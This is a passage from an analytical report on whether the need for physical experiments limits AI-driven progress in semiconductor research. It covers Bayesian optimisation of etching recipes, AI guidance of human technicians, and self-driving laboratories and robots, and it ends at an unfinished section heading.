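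The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Before any experiment, it makes the same guess, μ, for every recipe, with an uncertainty of σ. Suppose the first experiment gives a result of y. For a recipe at distance d from the tested one, the model then calculates:

similarity: s = e<sup>−d²/(2ℓ²)</sup>

prediction: μ + s(y − μ)

uncertainty: σ√(1 − s²)

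The constant ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Close to the tested recipe, s is near 1, so the prediction is near y and the uncertainty is small. Far away, s is near 0 and the model returns to its original guess. With more than one experiment, the calculation also uses the similarities between the tested recipes.

Suppose an engineer wants the fastest etching rate and can change only the power. The first guess is 100 nanometres a minute, give or take 20, and ℓ is 2 kilowatts. A first experiment at 4 kilowatts gives a rate of 110. The score here is the prediction plus the uncertainty.

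| Power | Prediction after the first experiment | Score | Prediction after the second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW | 109 ± 9 | 118 | 118 ± 7 | 125 |
| 7 kW | 103 ± 19 | 122 | Tested: 130 | – |
| 8 kW | 101 ± 20 | 121 | 126 ± 9 | 135 |
| 10 kW | 100 ± 20 | 120 | 110 ± 19 | 129 |

After the first experiment, the best predicted result is at 5 kilowatts, but a test so close to 4 would add little information. The method therefore chooses 7 kilowatts, and the result is 130. It then chooses 8 kilowatts, which is close to the setting with the best result so far but still has a fairly uncertain outcome.

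With only one setting, a few experiments cover most of the range, but an etching recipe with 11 settings and ten possible values for each has 100 billion combinations. Nearly all of them are so far from any tested recipe that the model's prediction stays at its original estimate, as it did for 10 kilowatts after the first experiment.

### Engineers first, algorithms last

This explains much of what happened in Lam's etching game. The target was a hole about 2,500 nanometres deep and 200 nanometres wide, and a recipe had to meet requirements on six measurements at once. The three search algorithms that competed with the engineers all used Bayesian optimisation, and each made 100 attempts. Every attempt began with 32 random recipes, after which the algorithm chose one recipe at a time. The best engineer met the target for $105,000. One algorithm beat that cost in less than 1% of its attempts,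 another in 2% and the third in 11%. Kanarik and colleagues stopped attempts that reached $105,000, but they let one continue to see what would happen, and it met the target at $739,000.

The engineers improved quickly at first because they knew roughly what each setting did. They slowed near the target, where a change that corrected one measurement often spoiled another. This suggested having engineers start the work and algorithms finish it.

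To test this, Kanarik and colleagues gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five handover points, A to E. They also restricted the search to a range of settings the engineer considered sensible. This restriction alone raised the chance that a random recipe would meet the target 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%.

At point A, the earliest handover, the algorithms beat the engineer in only 20% to 43% of attempts, so handing over was more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. Point C was the best handover point for all three algorithms. The strongest, which used a Gaussian process and a scoring rule like the one in the example, had a median total cost of $52,000 when it took over there. Later handovers raised the total cost again, because the engineer's extra experiments cost money without helping the algorithm much.

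The strategy halved the cost, but it may not have saved time. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch instead of the engineers' four, so they paid the fixed cost of a batch more often. At the game's prices, $52,000 pays for 26 to 42 recipes, compared with the engineer's 84. But those recipes would take 10 to 26 learning cycles, compared with about 21 for the engineer alone.

A few extra cycles hardly matter for short etching tests, but 26 full-length factory runs of 120 days each would take more than eight years if done one after another. Algorithms that choose several recipes at once avoid some of this delay, but they choose each recipe in a batch without results from the others.

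Kanarik and colleagues found a similar pattern when other players' data guided the algorithms, although the savings varied. They couldn't say in advance when an engineer should hand over to the algorithm, and they studied only one simulated process step. They also expected engineers to resist algorithms that change many settings at once and give no explanation.

### What later systems have achieved

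Researchers have since tried to build systems with the knowledge of etching that the game's algorithms lacked. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include a researcher from Lam, describes one such method. It first trains a neural network to imitate an etching machine, then trains a second, smaller network to propose a recipe for a given target shape. The method then corrects the second network using feedback from the machine itself.

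Gu and colleagues report that their method found a recipe in five rounds, while the combination of engineer and algorithm needed at least 20 and a senior engineer needed 84. These figures are not comparable, because the last two come from the 2023 game, while the new method was run on a simulated machine with artificial data designed to resemble the game. The 84 also matches the number of recipes the best engineer tested, which took only about 21 batches. The count of five rounds also excludes the data needed to train the first network, which on a real machine would come from earlier experiments.

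Another obstacle to using the method on a real machine is that the correction step, as published, requires knowing how much each output would change if each setting changed slightly. A simulated machine can provide this without extra tests. On a real one, engineers would have to estimate it from the imitation or run extra tests, perhaps one for each of the 11 settings in every round.

Language models offer a different source of knowledge, because their training data includes text about the chemistry. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a wafer to two gases in turn. Each cycle normally adds a limited amount of material, however long the exposure lasts. The agents had to find the shortest exposure times that came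 close to this limit.

They usually succeeded, and the median result was within 2% of the limit. They needed an average of about 5 to 26 experiments, depending on the process and the starting point, which Yanguas-Gil considers comparable to the number human experts use. An earlier Gaussian-process method needed almost ten times as many, but it also had to optimise the times for flushing out the gases. In one test, simple hints such as an expected growth rate cut the number of experiments by about a third, which supports the idea that background knowledge can replace some experiments.

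The agents did much worse when the process broke the usual rule. In some tests, the film kept growing for as long as the exposure lasted, and the agents noticed this in only three to six of every ten runs. Their reasoning was mostly sound, but those that missed the problem generally hadn't tried long enough exposures to see it. Today's language models are considerably stronger than o3 and GPT-5 and might think to try longer exposures, but they would still need to run them to find the problem.

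Language models can also change what the search covers. *VPEvolve* (2026) points out that Bayesian optimisation can only tune settings that someone chose in advance, whereas engineers often add a new rule when they find a new kind of fault. It describes an agent that writes such rules for correcting lithography masks, using ten evaluations per case. Those evaluations use commercial software, so they provide no direct evidence about wafers.

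The best evidence from real wafers concerns a much simpler step, cutting a finished wafer into chips with a laser. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to tune 11 laser settings. To save effort, they checked the early cuts only under a microscope and left the slower tests, which break chips to measure their strength, until the search had narrowed.

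On production wafers, the search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the method did not reduce the number of physical experiments. It saved the engineer's time, because it automated the thinking and a technician could run the machine and make the measurements.

The method's best recipe cut 3.25 wafers an hour, 8% more than the engineer's 3.01, with similar chip strength. An engineer then started from this recipe and reached 4.03 wafers an hour, 34% more than the original 3.01. In Lam's game, the opposite order worked, with engineers going first and the algorithm second. Here, though, engineers had also set the limits of the search and decided how to weigh speed against quality before it began.

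Even after 174 rounds of experiments, Leeftink and colleagues' model was unreliable when the goal changed. They used the finished model, without new experiments, to find recipes that put more weight on speed or on strength. The strength recipe met the requirements but was no stronger than the engineer's. The speed recipe was fast, as predicted, but 16% of the cuts had cracked corners, which made it unusable.

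### Refinements and breakthroughs

Simulation and better-chosen experiments should reduce the need for physical experiments most when engineers adapt a process that already works. Engineers often do this to make a second machine produce the same results as the first. Kanarik and colleagues expect algorithms to do especially well at such retuning because the useful range of settings is already known. But they also argue that more data will always be necessary close to the target, where settings interact in complicated ways. Adapting a process would therefore probably still require some physical experiments.

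The evidence on breakthroughs is more indirect. No study compares the savings on a familiar process with those on a completely new material or transistor. The failures of atomic models at surfaces, the uncontrolled films in Yanguas-Gil's tests and the cracked corners all suggest that the savings would be smaller on something new, but none of them involves a major new chip technology.

One objection to treating physical experiments as a limit is that new chip technologies rarely depend on unknown laws of physics. Quantum mechanics already describes how atoms behave, so with enough computing power AI might predict a new material's properties before anyone makes it. This is a good reason to expect simulation to improve, especially for small, clean systems such as a perfect crystal.

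Real processes also depend on conditions that can't be derived from the laws of physics, such as the impurities in a gas or the state of a chamber's walls after a repair. This variation is one reason the etching game used a simulator. AI can reduce errors caused by too little computing power, but reducing those caused by a machine's unknown state requires measurements.

Simulation can still help with breakthroughs by ruling out bad ideas early. If it reduces a list of 100 possible photoresists to ten, chemists have 90 fewer to make and test. The remaining ten still need physical tests, and the one that succeeds needs as much tuning as any other new material.

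The mix of experiments therefore matters a lot. Suppose that experimenters spend half of their time on refinements and half on breakthroughs, and that AI cuts the first half by 90% and the second by 20%. The remaining work is 5% + 40%, or 45% of the original, so the same people could support about 2.2 times as much research. If refinements needed no experiments at all, the figure would rise only to 2.5. These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly the hardest experiments come to take up most of the remaining time. A large reduction in experiments on etching recipes would raise the ceiling on hardware progress much less if most experimenters work on something else.

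Once engineers have measured a new material thoroughly, they can use the data to calibrate simulations, and later changes become refinements. But each new generation of chips brings more unfamiliar conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, stacked-nanosheet transistors, new material combinations and three-dimensional designs have greatly increased the number of choices engineers face.

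## Can AI get more experiments out of human workers?

AI could probably get more hands-on work out of people by guiding them through unfamiliar tasks and freeing other staff to help with it. The number of experiments would rise by less, because many experiments have to wait for machines. Small demonstrations suggest that AI guidance helps novices with simple clean-room tasks, but the largest trial, which was in biology, found little benefit from mid-2025 language models.

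### How AI-directed labour would work

AI-directed labour is physical work that people do on instructions from AI. A technician might wear glasses with a camera and a microphone. The AI system compares the video with the written procedure, identifies the technician's current step and displays the next one. If the technician picks up the wrong part, the system warns them. For a fault that no procedure covers, it could request a closer view, suggest a test and use the result to choose the next step.

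A skilled job requires knowing what to do and being able to do it. AI guidance should help most with tasks that are easy once someone knows the steps, such as replacing a worn seal. It should help less with tasks where the movements take practice, such as exposing a tiny fault in a chip without destroying it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose earlier work led to Davidson's model of AI takeoff, gives an influential version of the argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He says that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and are paid mostly for this skill. If AI did the looking and deciding through a smartphone on a headset, people with no training in the field could do the work, and their manual labor would be worth more than their judgment.

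Shulman expects large gains from making workers more productive and from moving office workers into manual jobs. Raising typical workers to rich-country productivity might increase output five- to tenfold, since average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year and skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. He also suggests that physical movements make up only about 10% of work today, so moving office workers into manual jobs could expand manual labour by up to ten times within a rich country.

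He acknowledges that the five- to tenfold figure leaves out the time it takes to build new tools for these workers. That is a serious omission for chip research, where the tools include lithography scanners that take months to install.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that one of the biggest obstacles to rapid growth at TSMC and ASML is a shortage of skills and training, not of people, and that AI could supply the skills. He also doubts that physical experiments would limit progress tightly, because researchers could plan them better and run many at once, day and night. He has looked for a process slow enough to prevent fast growth and has not found a good candidate. Full-length wafer runs are one possibility, although Rapidus's plans suggest that better-organised factories could make them much shorter.

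The Samsung engineer holds almost the opposite view, that technicians are quick to train and machines are scarce. The two may be thinking of different jobs. If most hands-on research work resembles routine maintenance, AI guidance would relieve a shortage that money could fix anyway. AI guidance would matter more if the work depends on specialists with years of experience.

### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

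*The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar published by Forethought, estimates that AI-directed labour could bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold before robots take over the work. The estimate is the product of three factors, which comes to 12 before rounding. The last column of the table is a judgement about chip research and does not come from the note.

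| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis | In chip experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average | Applies to hands-on work, but not to machine time |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | Probably much smaller, because the leading firms are already among the best |
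| More manual workers | About 2 | A guess at how many people would leave desk jobs | Could be larger, but only after training |

Davidson and Hadshar also cite pay data to support the factor for better workers: American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. But the best workers may also be stronger, more dexterous or more motivated, and instructions can't transfer all of that. The factor could also be too low for chip research if a few specialists can repair faults that an average technician can't.

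Some of the gain from better workers and better management comes from better decisions. The growth models for chip research already assume that AI does all the thinking, so adding the full tenfold gain would count the benefit of those decisions twice. For example, when AI chooses a better etching recipe, fewer experiments are needed, but the technician still takes as long to change the seals.

The factor of 3 for better-run organisations is the hardest to apply to chips. TSMC and ASML lead their industries, so they have few better-run firms to copy. They could still shorten their queues, but they might have to buy more machines or make fewer chips.

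By contrast, the factor of 2 for more workers may be too low for chips. It describes a whole economy, which has a limited number of office workers to move. The specialists behind a leading chip process seem to be so few that a country could multiply their number many times with negligible loss elsewhere.

### How many more experiments would that mean?

If a machine spends 20% of its time broken or waiting for a technician, more and better technicians could at most eliminate that downtime. The machine could then process 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many wafers, and adding more technicians would not increase output further. But ten times as many people could prepare nearly ten times as many samples by hand, as long as there are enough microscopes to examine them.

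The hypothetical budget from the growth models, with weights of 0.175 for experimenters and 0.3 for machines, allows a rough estimate for the whole mix. Once AI thinking is so abundant that research is near its ceiling, only these two inputs matter, and experimenters account for 0.175/0.475, or about 0.37, of their combined weight. If the two combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, ten times as much hands-on work multiplies research input by 10<sup>0.37</sup>, or about 2.3.

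A gain of 2.3 times would still be valuable, but it is far from tenfold. This estimate could also be too high, because extra technicians can only partly make up for missing machines. If experimenters started out much scarcer than machines, the gain would be larger until machines became the scarce input.

The gain would also happen only once. When every technician works as well as the best, more guidance adds little, and the number of experiments again grows only as fast as companies add people and machines.

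### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest relevant trial. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on basic biology tasks.

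The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group grew cells successfully more often (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of significance. AI users succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

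Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes both no benefit and a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

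These results show that success on written tests can reveal little about how much a model helps in practice. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like.

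The trial was a hard test for AI guidance. Participants received goals but no procedures, had no training on the equipment, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They typed questions into a laptop, and 40% never uploaded a picture. A chip technician would have experienced colleagues and written procedures. An AI system directing the technician would watch the work and intervene without being asked.

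Some of the AI group's difficulties were also cognitive. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Current models would probably make these mistakes less often, so they should improve on the 2025 results, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them.

### Goggles in the clean room

The evidence closest to chip work comes from a Harvard clean room. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) describes APEX, a system that guides people through mixed-reality goggles. The goggles record what the wearer sees and can track their hands and eyes. One AI agent writes the plan, another describes each image, a third works out which step the wearer has reached, and a fourth looks for mistakes and gives advice. APEX also uses recordings of experts doing the same steps.

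Lin and colleagues compared novices who used APEX with novices who had only an equipment manual. In an eight-step plasma etching process, novices with only the manual often failed to finish, while those with APEX performed about as well as an experienced user in a single session. APEX users also coated a wafer with a film of the right thickness on their first attempt. Lin and colleagues say such skills normally take months or years of mentoring to learn.

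This suggests that AI can help people with no experience operate simple chipmaking equipment. But it was a demonstration, not a randomised trial, and apparently had only a few people in each group. A manual is also a weak comparison, because a new technician would normally have a human trainer. And following eight steps on a working machine is much easier than finding out why a machine has failed.

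APEX may also help experienced people. In one test, it detected that someone had entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of the correct 50 watts for 30 seconds. Its average accuracy across four kinds of deliberate mistake was 96%. It also helped researchers find the right settings for a polymer film with two measurements, compared with 12 for a full sweep, though a good engineer would probably not need a full sweep either.

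A team at Stanford and Princeton built LabOS, a similar system for biology. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists with a week of LabOS training matched experts on a procedure that increases the amount of a protein in cells. Le Cong, one of the project's leaders, judged the results and said he couldn't tell them apart. Kourosh Darvish, a scientist outside the project, called the direction promising but said the field needs common standards for evaluating such systems.

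Studies from other workplaces report smaller benefits. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes an assembly test in which gaze tracking cut the time workers spent selecting parts by 18%, from 47.5 to 39 seconds. That result excludes the rest of the assembly. In simulated medical emergencies, crews whose smart glasses connected them to a remote doctor had fewer communication breakdowns than crews with radios, but their calls took longer than phone calls. Guidance takes time, so it is less useful to workers who already know the task.

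No randomised trial seems to have tested AI guidance for technicians in chip factories. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that studies of smart glasses should measure completion time, repeated work, quality at the first attempt and workload, as well as recognition accuracy. For chip research, a useful trial would give some technicians AI guidance and others a human trainer, then compare how long machines stay out of service.

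### More shifts

Companies have other ways to get more experiments out of people, and longer hours are the simplest. In 2014, TSMC started the "Night Hawk Program" to overtake Intel with its 10-nanometre process, which it planned to put into production in 2016. More than 400 research specialists worked in three shifts, for 30% more base pay and 50% more bonus than their colleagues, according to *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014).

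TSMC roughly kept to this schedule, starting production around the end of 2016 and shipping large volumes in 2017. Intel's 10-nanometre process did not reach large volumes until 2019. But it is hard to tell how much the night shifts contributed, because Intel was attempting a denser and more difficult process, and TSMC had no day-only team working on the same problem for comparison.

Adding shifts helps most when an experiment would otherwise stop overnight. If a test takes eight hours and someone has to be present throughout, one shift can complete one learning cycle a day, while three shifts can complete three. A laboratory that went from a 40-hour week to running around the clock would have 4.2 times as many working hours, but it would need more than four times as many people. A full-length factory run gains much less, because the factory already processes wafers at night.

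AI could provide part of this benefit with only technicians on the night shift. Much of a researcher's work is reading the latest measurements and choosing the next recipe, which AI could do at any hour.

Chip factories already run day and night, so extra shifts would add little there. An anonymous technician's Glassdoor review, *Good Pay, Good Benefits, but Awful Management and Culture*, describes four crews at TSMC whose 12-hour day and night shifts cover the whole week. Extra shifts could add more in failure-analysis laboratories and equipment makers' workshops, if those close in the evening.

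### Retraining and hiring

If AI takes over the desk work in chip research, process engineers would be the best candidates to become experimenters, because they already know what the machines do and how they fail. A circuit designer would start close to the level of a new recruit.

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) warns that AI will raise productivity less if displaced workers move to new jobs slowly or end up in tasks where they produce less than before. A senior circuit designer who becomes a beginner technician, for example, may produce less, but the move could still be worthwhile if AI can do the design work and nobody else is available to run the experiments.

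Chip companies have some experience moving workers between jobs. In 2023, TSMC filled 63.8% of its vacancies through internal transfers and also hired 6,133 new employees. Few of the transfers were probably from desk jobs to clean rooms, so they are weak evidence that such moves would be easy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association projected in 2023 that the US chip industry would be about 67,000 workers short by 2030, and that about 39% of the missing workers would be technicians. The association lobbies for public spending on training, so it has a reason to emphasise shortages. There seem to be no separate shortage figures for the technicians who run research experiments.

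Training time limits how fast the number of specialists can grow, because experienced people have to teach newcomers. Suppose each specialist in a research line can train one person at a time. If training takes two years, the number of specialists can double every two years, or grow about 41% a year. If AI guidance cut training to six months, the number could double every six months. At either rate, specialists would probably increase faster than advanced machines, so machines would soon be the scarce input. If training takes seven years, about the minimum experience of the senior engineers in Lam's etching game, the number of specialists grows by only about 10% a year.

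### Safety, secrecy and willingness

Experimenters seem cautious about AI guidance. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on scientific work, including three from a nuclear fusion company. The interviewees gave three main reasons for not using AI in this work: the consequences of mistakes would be too serious, AI tools are awkward to use in places such as clean rooms, and AI lacks an expert's tacit knowledge. Fusion researchers, for example, judge partly by touch whether they are handling a tiny fuel capsule correctly, and a camera can't record touch. Most interviewees were thinking of chatbots, and none worked in chip manufacturing, so they may have underestimated systems like APEX.

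Mistakes can do serious harm in chip research, where some machines use toxic or flammable gases. If a system has a 96% chance of catching each mistake, and a novice makes ten, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or about 66%. About one time in three, at least one mistake gets through. That may be acceptable when the worst result is a ruined test wafer, but not when a mistake could injure someone or contaminate a scanner. Companies would probably start with low-risk tasks and keep experienced people nearby, which would reduce the saving.

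Secrecy could also slow adoption. APEX sends what it records to language models that run in the cloud, and Lin and colleagues say this causes delays and weakens data security. Chipmakers guard their processes closely and may not let video of them leave the building. Running the AI on the company's own computers would solve most of this problem.

People may also dislike being directed by AI. The people Hou and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to keep records, watch over experiments and do chores, and one worried about losing the chance to do the actual work herself. If AI directed the work, it would instead make the interesting decisions while people did the chores under constant observation.

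Long hours are already unpopular. A SemiWiki summary of a New York Times report describes 12-hour days and night-time emergency calls at TSMC in Taiwan, and links delays at its Arizona factory to a clash over workplace culture. T0@st reports in *TSMC Boss Responds to Reports of Brutal Corporate Culture* that TSMC's American operation had a 27% approval rating on Glassdoor, while Intel had 85% from many more reviews. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, responded that people unwilling to work shifts should not enter the industry.

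Higher pay could persuade more people to do this work, as it presumably did for the Night Hawk researchers. But workers compare their pay with what rivals offer. A former TSMC engineer told Herald Corp that colleagues were furious about their workload after Samsung agreed to much larger bonuses. If experimenters became the main limit on hardware progress, chipmakers would have good reason to outbid each other for them, though hiring a rival's specialists would not increase the total number of specialists.

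## Could machines take over the experiments, and would that end the limit?

Machines could probably take over much of the hands-on work in chip research before capable robots exist, because many tasks are repeated often enough to justify a dedicated machine. Automating repairs, prototype building and the handling of unusual samples will probably require general-purpose robots, which did not yet seem reliable enough in late 2026. Even with such robots, experiments would take machine time and involve unavoidable waiting, so the limit on hardware progress would rise but not disappear.

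### Machines built for one task

Fixed automation does one task in one place, like the overhead vehicles that carry wafers around a factory. A general robot could replace a seal in the morning and prepare a microscope sample in the afternoon. A company could replace an experimenter with either one general robot or twenty machines that each do one part of the job, so experiments may not have to wait for capable robots.

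*Robotic chip-scale nanofabrication for superior consistency* (2025) describes a robot that does one such part, dissolving a patterned coating on small research chips. The robot finds each chip with a camera and picks it up with tweezers. For one type of component, the average electrical resistance varied by 2.1% between the robot's chips and by 7.2% between chips that several people had made. A single expert might be as consistent as the robot. But less random variation makes it easier to see the effect of a changed setting. With a spread of 7.2%, researchers would need about 12 times as many chips to measure an average as precisely as they could with a spread of 2.1%, because the number needed grows with the square of the spread.

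Fixed automation is hard to adapt to change. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) points out that specialised systems can often vary only the ingredients within a fixed procedure, while researchers frequently change the procedure itself. Such systems are also too expensive for many laboratories. One remedy is to build standard modules for weighing, grinding or measuring and connect them as needed, but some manufacturers prefer proprietary standards that keep their customers from switching.

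AI could lower the cost of automation. In a made-up example, a machine that replaces seals costs $500,000, including $400,000 for engineers to design and program it, while a technician charges $50 per seal. The machine pays for itself after 10,000 seals. If AI did the engineering for almost nothing, the machine would pay for itself after about 2,000. More tasks would then be worth automating, though a research line that often changes its equipment might never replace 2,000 seals of the same kind.

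### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its cycle:

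1. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients for a target material, and another model proposes a temperature.
2. Machines weigh and mix the powders, and a robot arm loads them into a furnace.
3. The furnace holds the samples at the chosen temperature for four hours.
4. Robots grind each cooled sample and place it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.
5. Software estimates from the X-ray pattern which compounds the sample contains.
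6. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. The original paper reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Other scientists objected that the X-ray patterns did not clearly identify some of the compounds and that some of the materials were not new. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 successes, called four inconclusive, and removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science.

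The robots did make and measure hundreds of samples. The dispute was over how to interpret the results and whether the claims of novelty were correct. Those are cognitive tasks, so stronger AI could fix part of what went wrong without better hardware.

The failed targets show a limit of fixed automation. Seventeen targets clearly failed, eleven of them because the ingredients reacted too slowly. The A-Lab could not grind a sample partway through and heat it again, so the researchers ground samples by hand, reheated them at higher temperatures and obtained two more materials. People also loaded the powders and containers before each campaign, cleaned the sample holders, refilled supplies and dealt with hardware faults.

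### Self-driving laboratories closer to chipmaking

More recent systems grow thin films, which is closer to what a chip factory does. In *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a laser to deposit a crystalline oxide. The system grew each film on a different strip of the same small crystal, so nobody had to load a new sample between experiments. An electron beam reflected off the growing film, and a neural network estimated the quality of the crystal from the resulting pattern. Bayesian optimisation then chose the next temperature, oxygen pressure and laser rate.

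Each cycle took about 20 minutes, and the system settled on a recipe after 27 of them, or about nine hours. Liang and colleagues say this is roughly 30 times fewer experiments than testing all 1,000 combinations on a grid. An engineer wouldn't test all 1,000 either, so that comparison overstates the savings. The speed is more impressive, because an engineer who made and measured one film each working day would need more than five weeks for 27 films.

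Much of this speed came from measuring the film inside the machine. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a system in which a robot arm moves samples in and out of the deposition chamber, but a person carries each one to an optical instrument. Automating that step would allow up to five experiments in a row before someone had to load more samples. It needs only a simple transfer device, so it is an example of manual work that can be automated without a general robot.

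AI agents have also started to write recipes for such equipment. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent that controls a real deposition machine, and reports tests of how well the finished mirrors reflect X-rays. According to the paper, no earlier language model had written a recipe in a real machine's own code and had the result compared with that of a human recipe using a structural measurement.

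These systems each automate one deposition process, while making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps. The systems could still help with short-loop experiments. But results from a small research chamber may not carry over to a production machine, so engineers would have to retune the recipe there.

### What stops the machines

Better algorithms for choosing experiments don't fix the most common problems in self-driving laboratories. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) finds that slightly weak algorithms cause fewer failures than physical problems the software did not account for, such as clogged dispensers, ageing chemicals and drifting instruments.

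The A-Lab's equipment had an average fault rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. If a sample has that chance of a fault at each of the three stations, about 11% of samples run into a fault, which means two or three faults a day. People could fix a fault at one station while the others kept running. But at the same rate, only 2% of samples would get through 100 steps without a fault.

Chip factories already take wafers through far more than 100 steps, so their transport and handling must be much more reliable. They have an advantage over chemistry laboratories because wafers have a standard size and travel in standard containers. Fixed automation is therefore especially promising for experiments on ordinary wafers, but less so for the broken chips and loose parts that also pass through a research line.

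*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent-run laboratory where most faults, such as a sensor that stops responding, are brief and end when the software reconnects to the equipment. After some other faults, a person on site has to take responsibility for the equipment before the system resets. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) lists maintenance and reconfiguration as open research problems for laboratory robots, which need hardware that is easier to service before they can work with less human support.

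People might be able to make some repairs remotely. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), operators used a camera view and a joystick-like device to control an ordinary robot arm. Their tasks were to finish an interrupted transfer, fetch a missing rack and pick up a fallen vial. They tended to work faster when separate controls handled some of the rotations, though the study was small. If remote repair proves reliable, one experimenter could look after several laboratories, and the fixed automation in each would need fewer people on site.

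### How good are general robots?

The leading approach to general robots uses vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats "contact-rich" manipulation, in which a robot must control its movements while touching or pressing on something, as an unsolved problem for laboratory work. Fitting a seal or loosening a stuck screw requires this skill.

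*LabRobFail* (2026) says that poor reliability limits the use of general robots in chemistry laboratories, where many steps are dangerous or impossible to undo. It provides more than 20,000 simulated runs to help robots recognise their mistakes, covering 11 types of failure, from faulty perception and bad grips to steps in the wrong order. These data may help robots learn to recover, but they don't show how often a real robot succeeds.

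Nobody seems to have published success rates for general robots that service chipmaking equipment, prepare unusual chips for a microscope or recover from errors during such work. This gap is serious because the case for a long wait depends on those tasks. Scores for simpler tasks would be a poor substitute, especially if they only measure whether the robot completed the movement. Xu and colleagues warn that a completed task is not the same as a valid experiment. For example, a robot could fit a seal that looks right but leaks slightly and spoils the next twenty wafers.

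Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robots will lag behind AI because of their poor hands as well as their software. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands the article gives as examples have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Better hands need new materials, sensors and artificial muscles, which AI can't develop by reasoning alone. Someone has to build prototypes and test, for instance, whether an artificial skin survives a month of heavy use.

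If this is right, robots face the same limit as chips, because a shortage of people to run physical experiments would also slow the development of robots meant to do that work. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by two founders of a robotics company, supports this from experience. They say a research robot has hundreds of moving parts and stops when any one fails. They also say testing new software on real robots can take days or weeks, because someone has to run the tests and reset the scene after every attempt. Their company sells a solution to this problem, so they have a reason to stress it.

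A reader's comment on the Inference article makes a good counterargument. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so very capable AI should be able to as well. AI could then do any task that a person can do through a robot, without better hardware. For example, AI that controlled Lam Research's maintenance robot as well as a technician does could automate that robot's work without any progress in robot hands.

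Inference Magazine's argument about hands concerns what it would take for robots to do all human physical work, which is more than chip research needs. A robot in a chip factory can use a special tool instead of fingers, and equipment makers can redesign their machines to be easier for robots to service. Work on prototypes and unfamiliar faults is most likely to need something like a human hand, because nobody knows in advance which tool to build.

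### What chipmakers plan and what they have done

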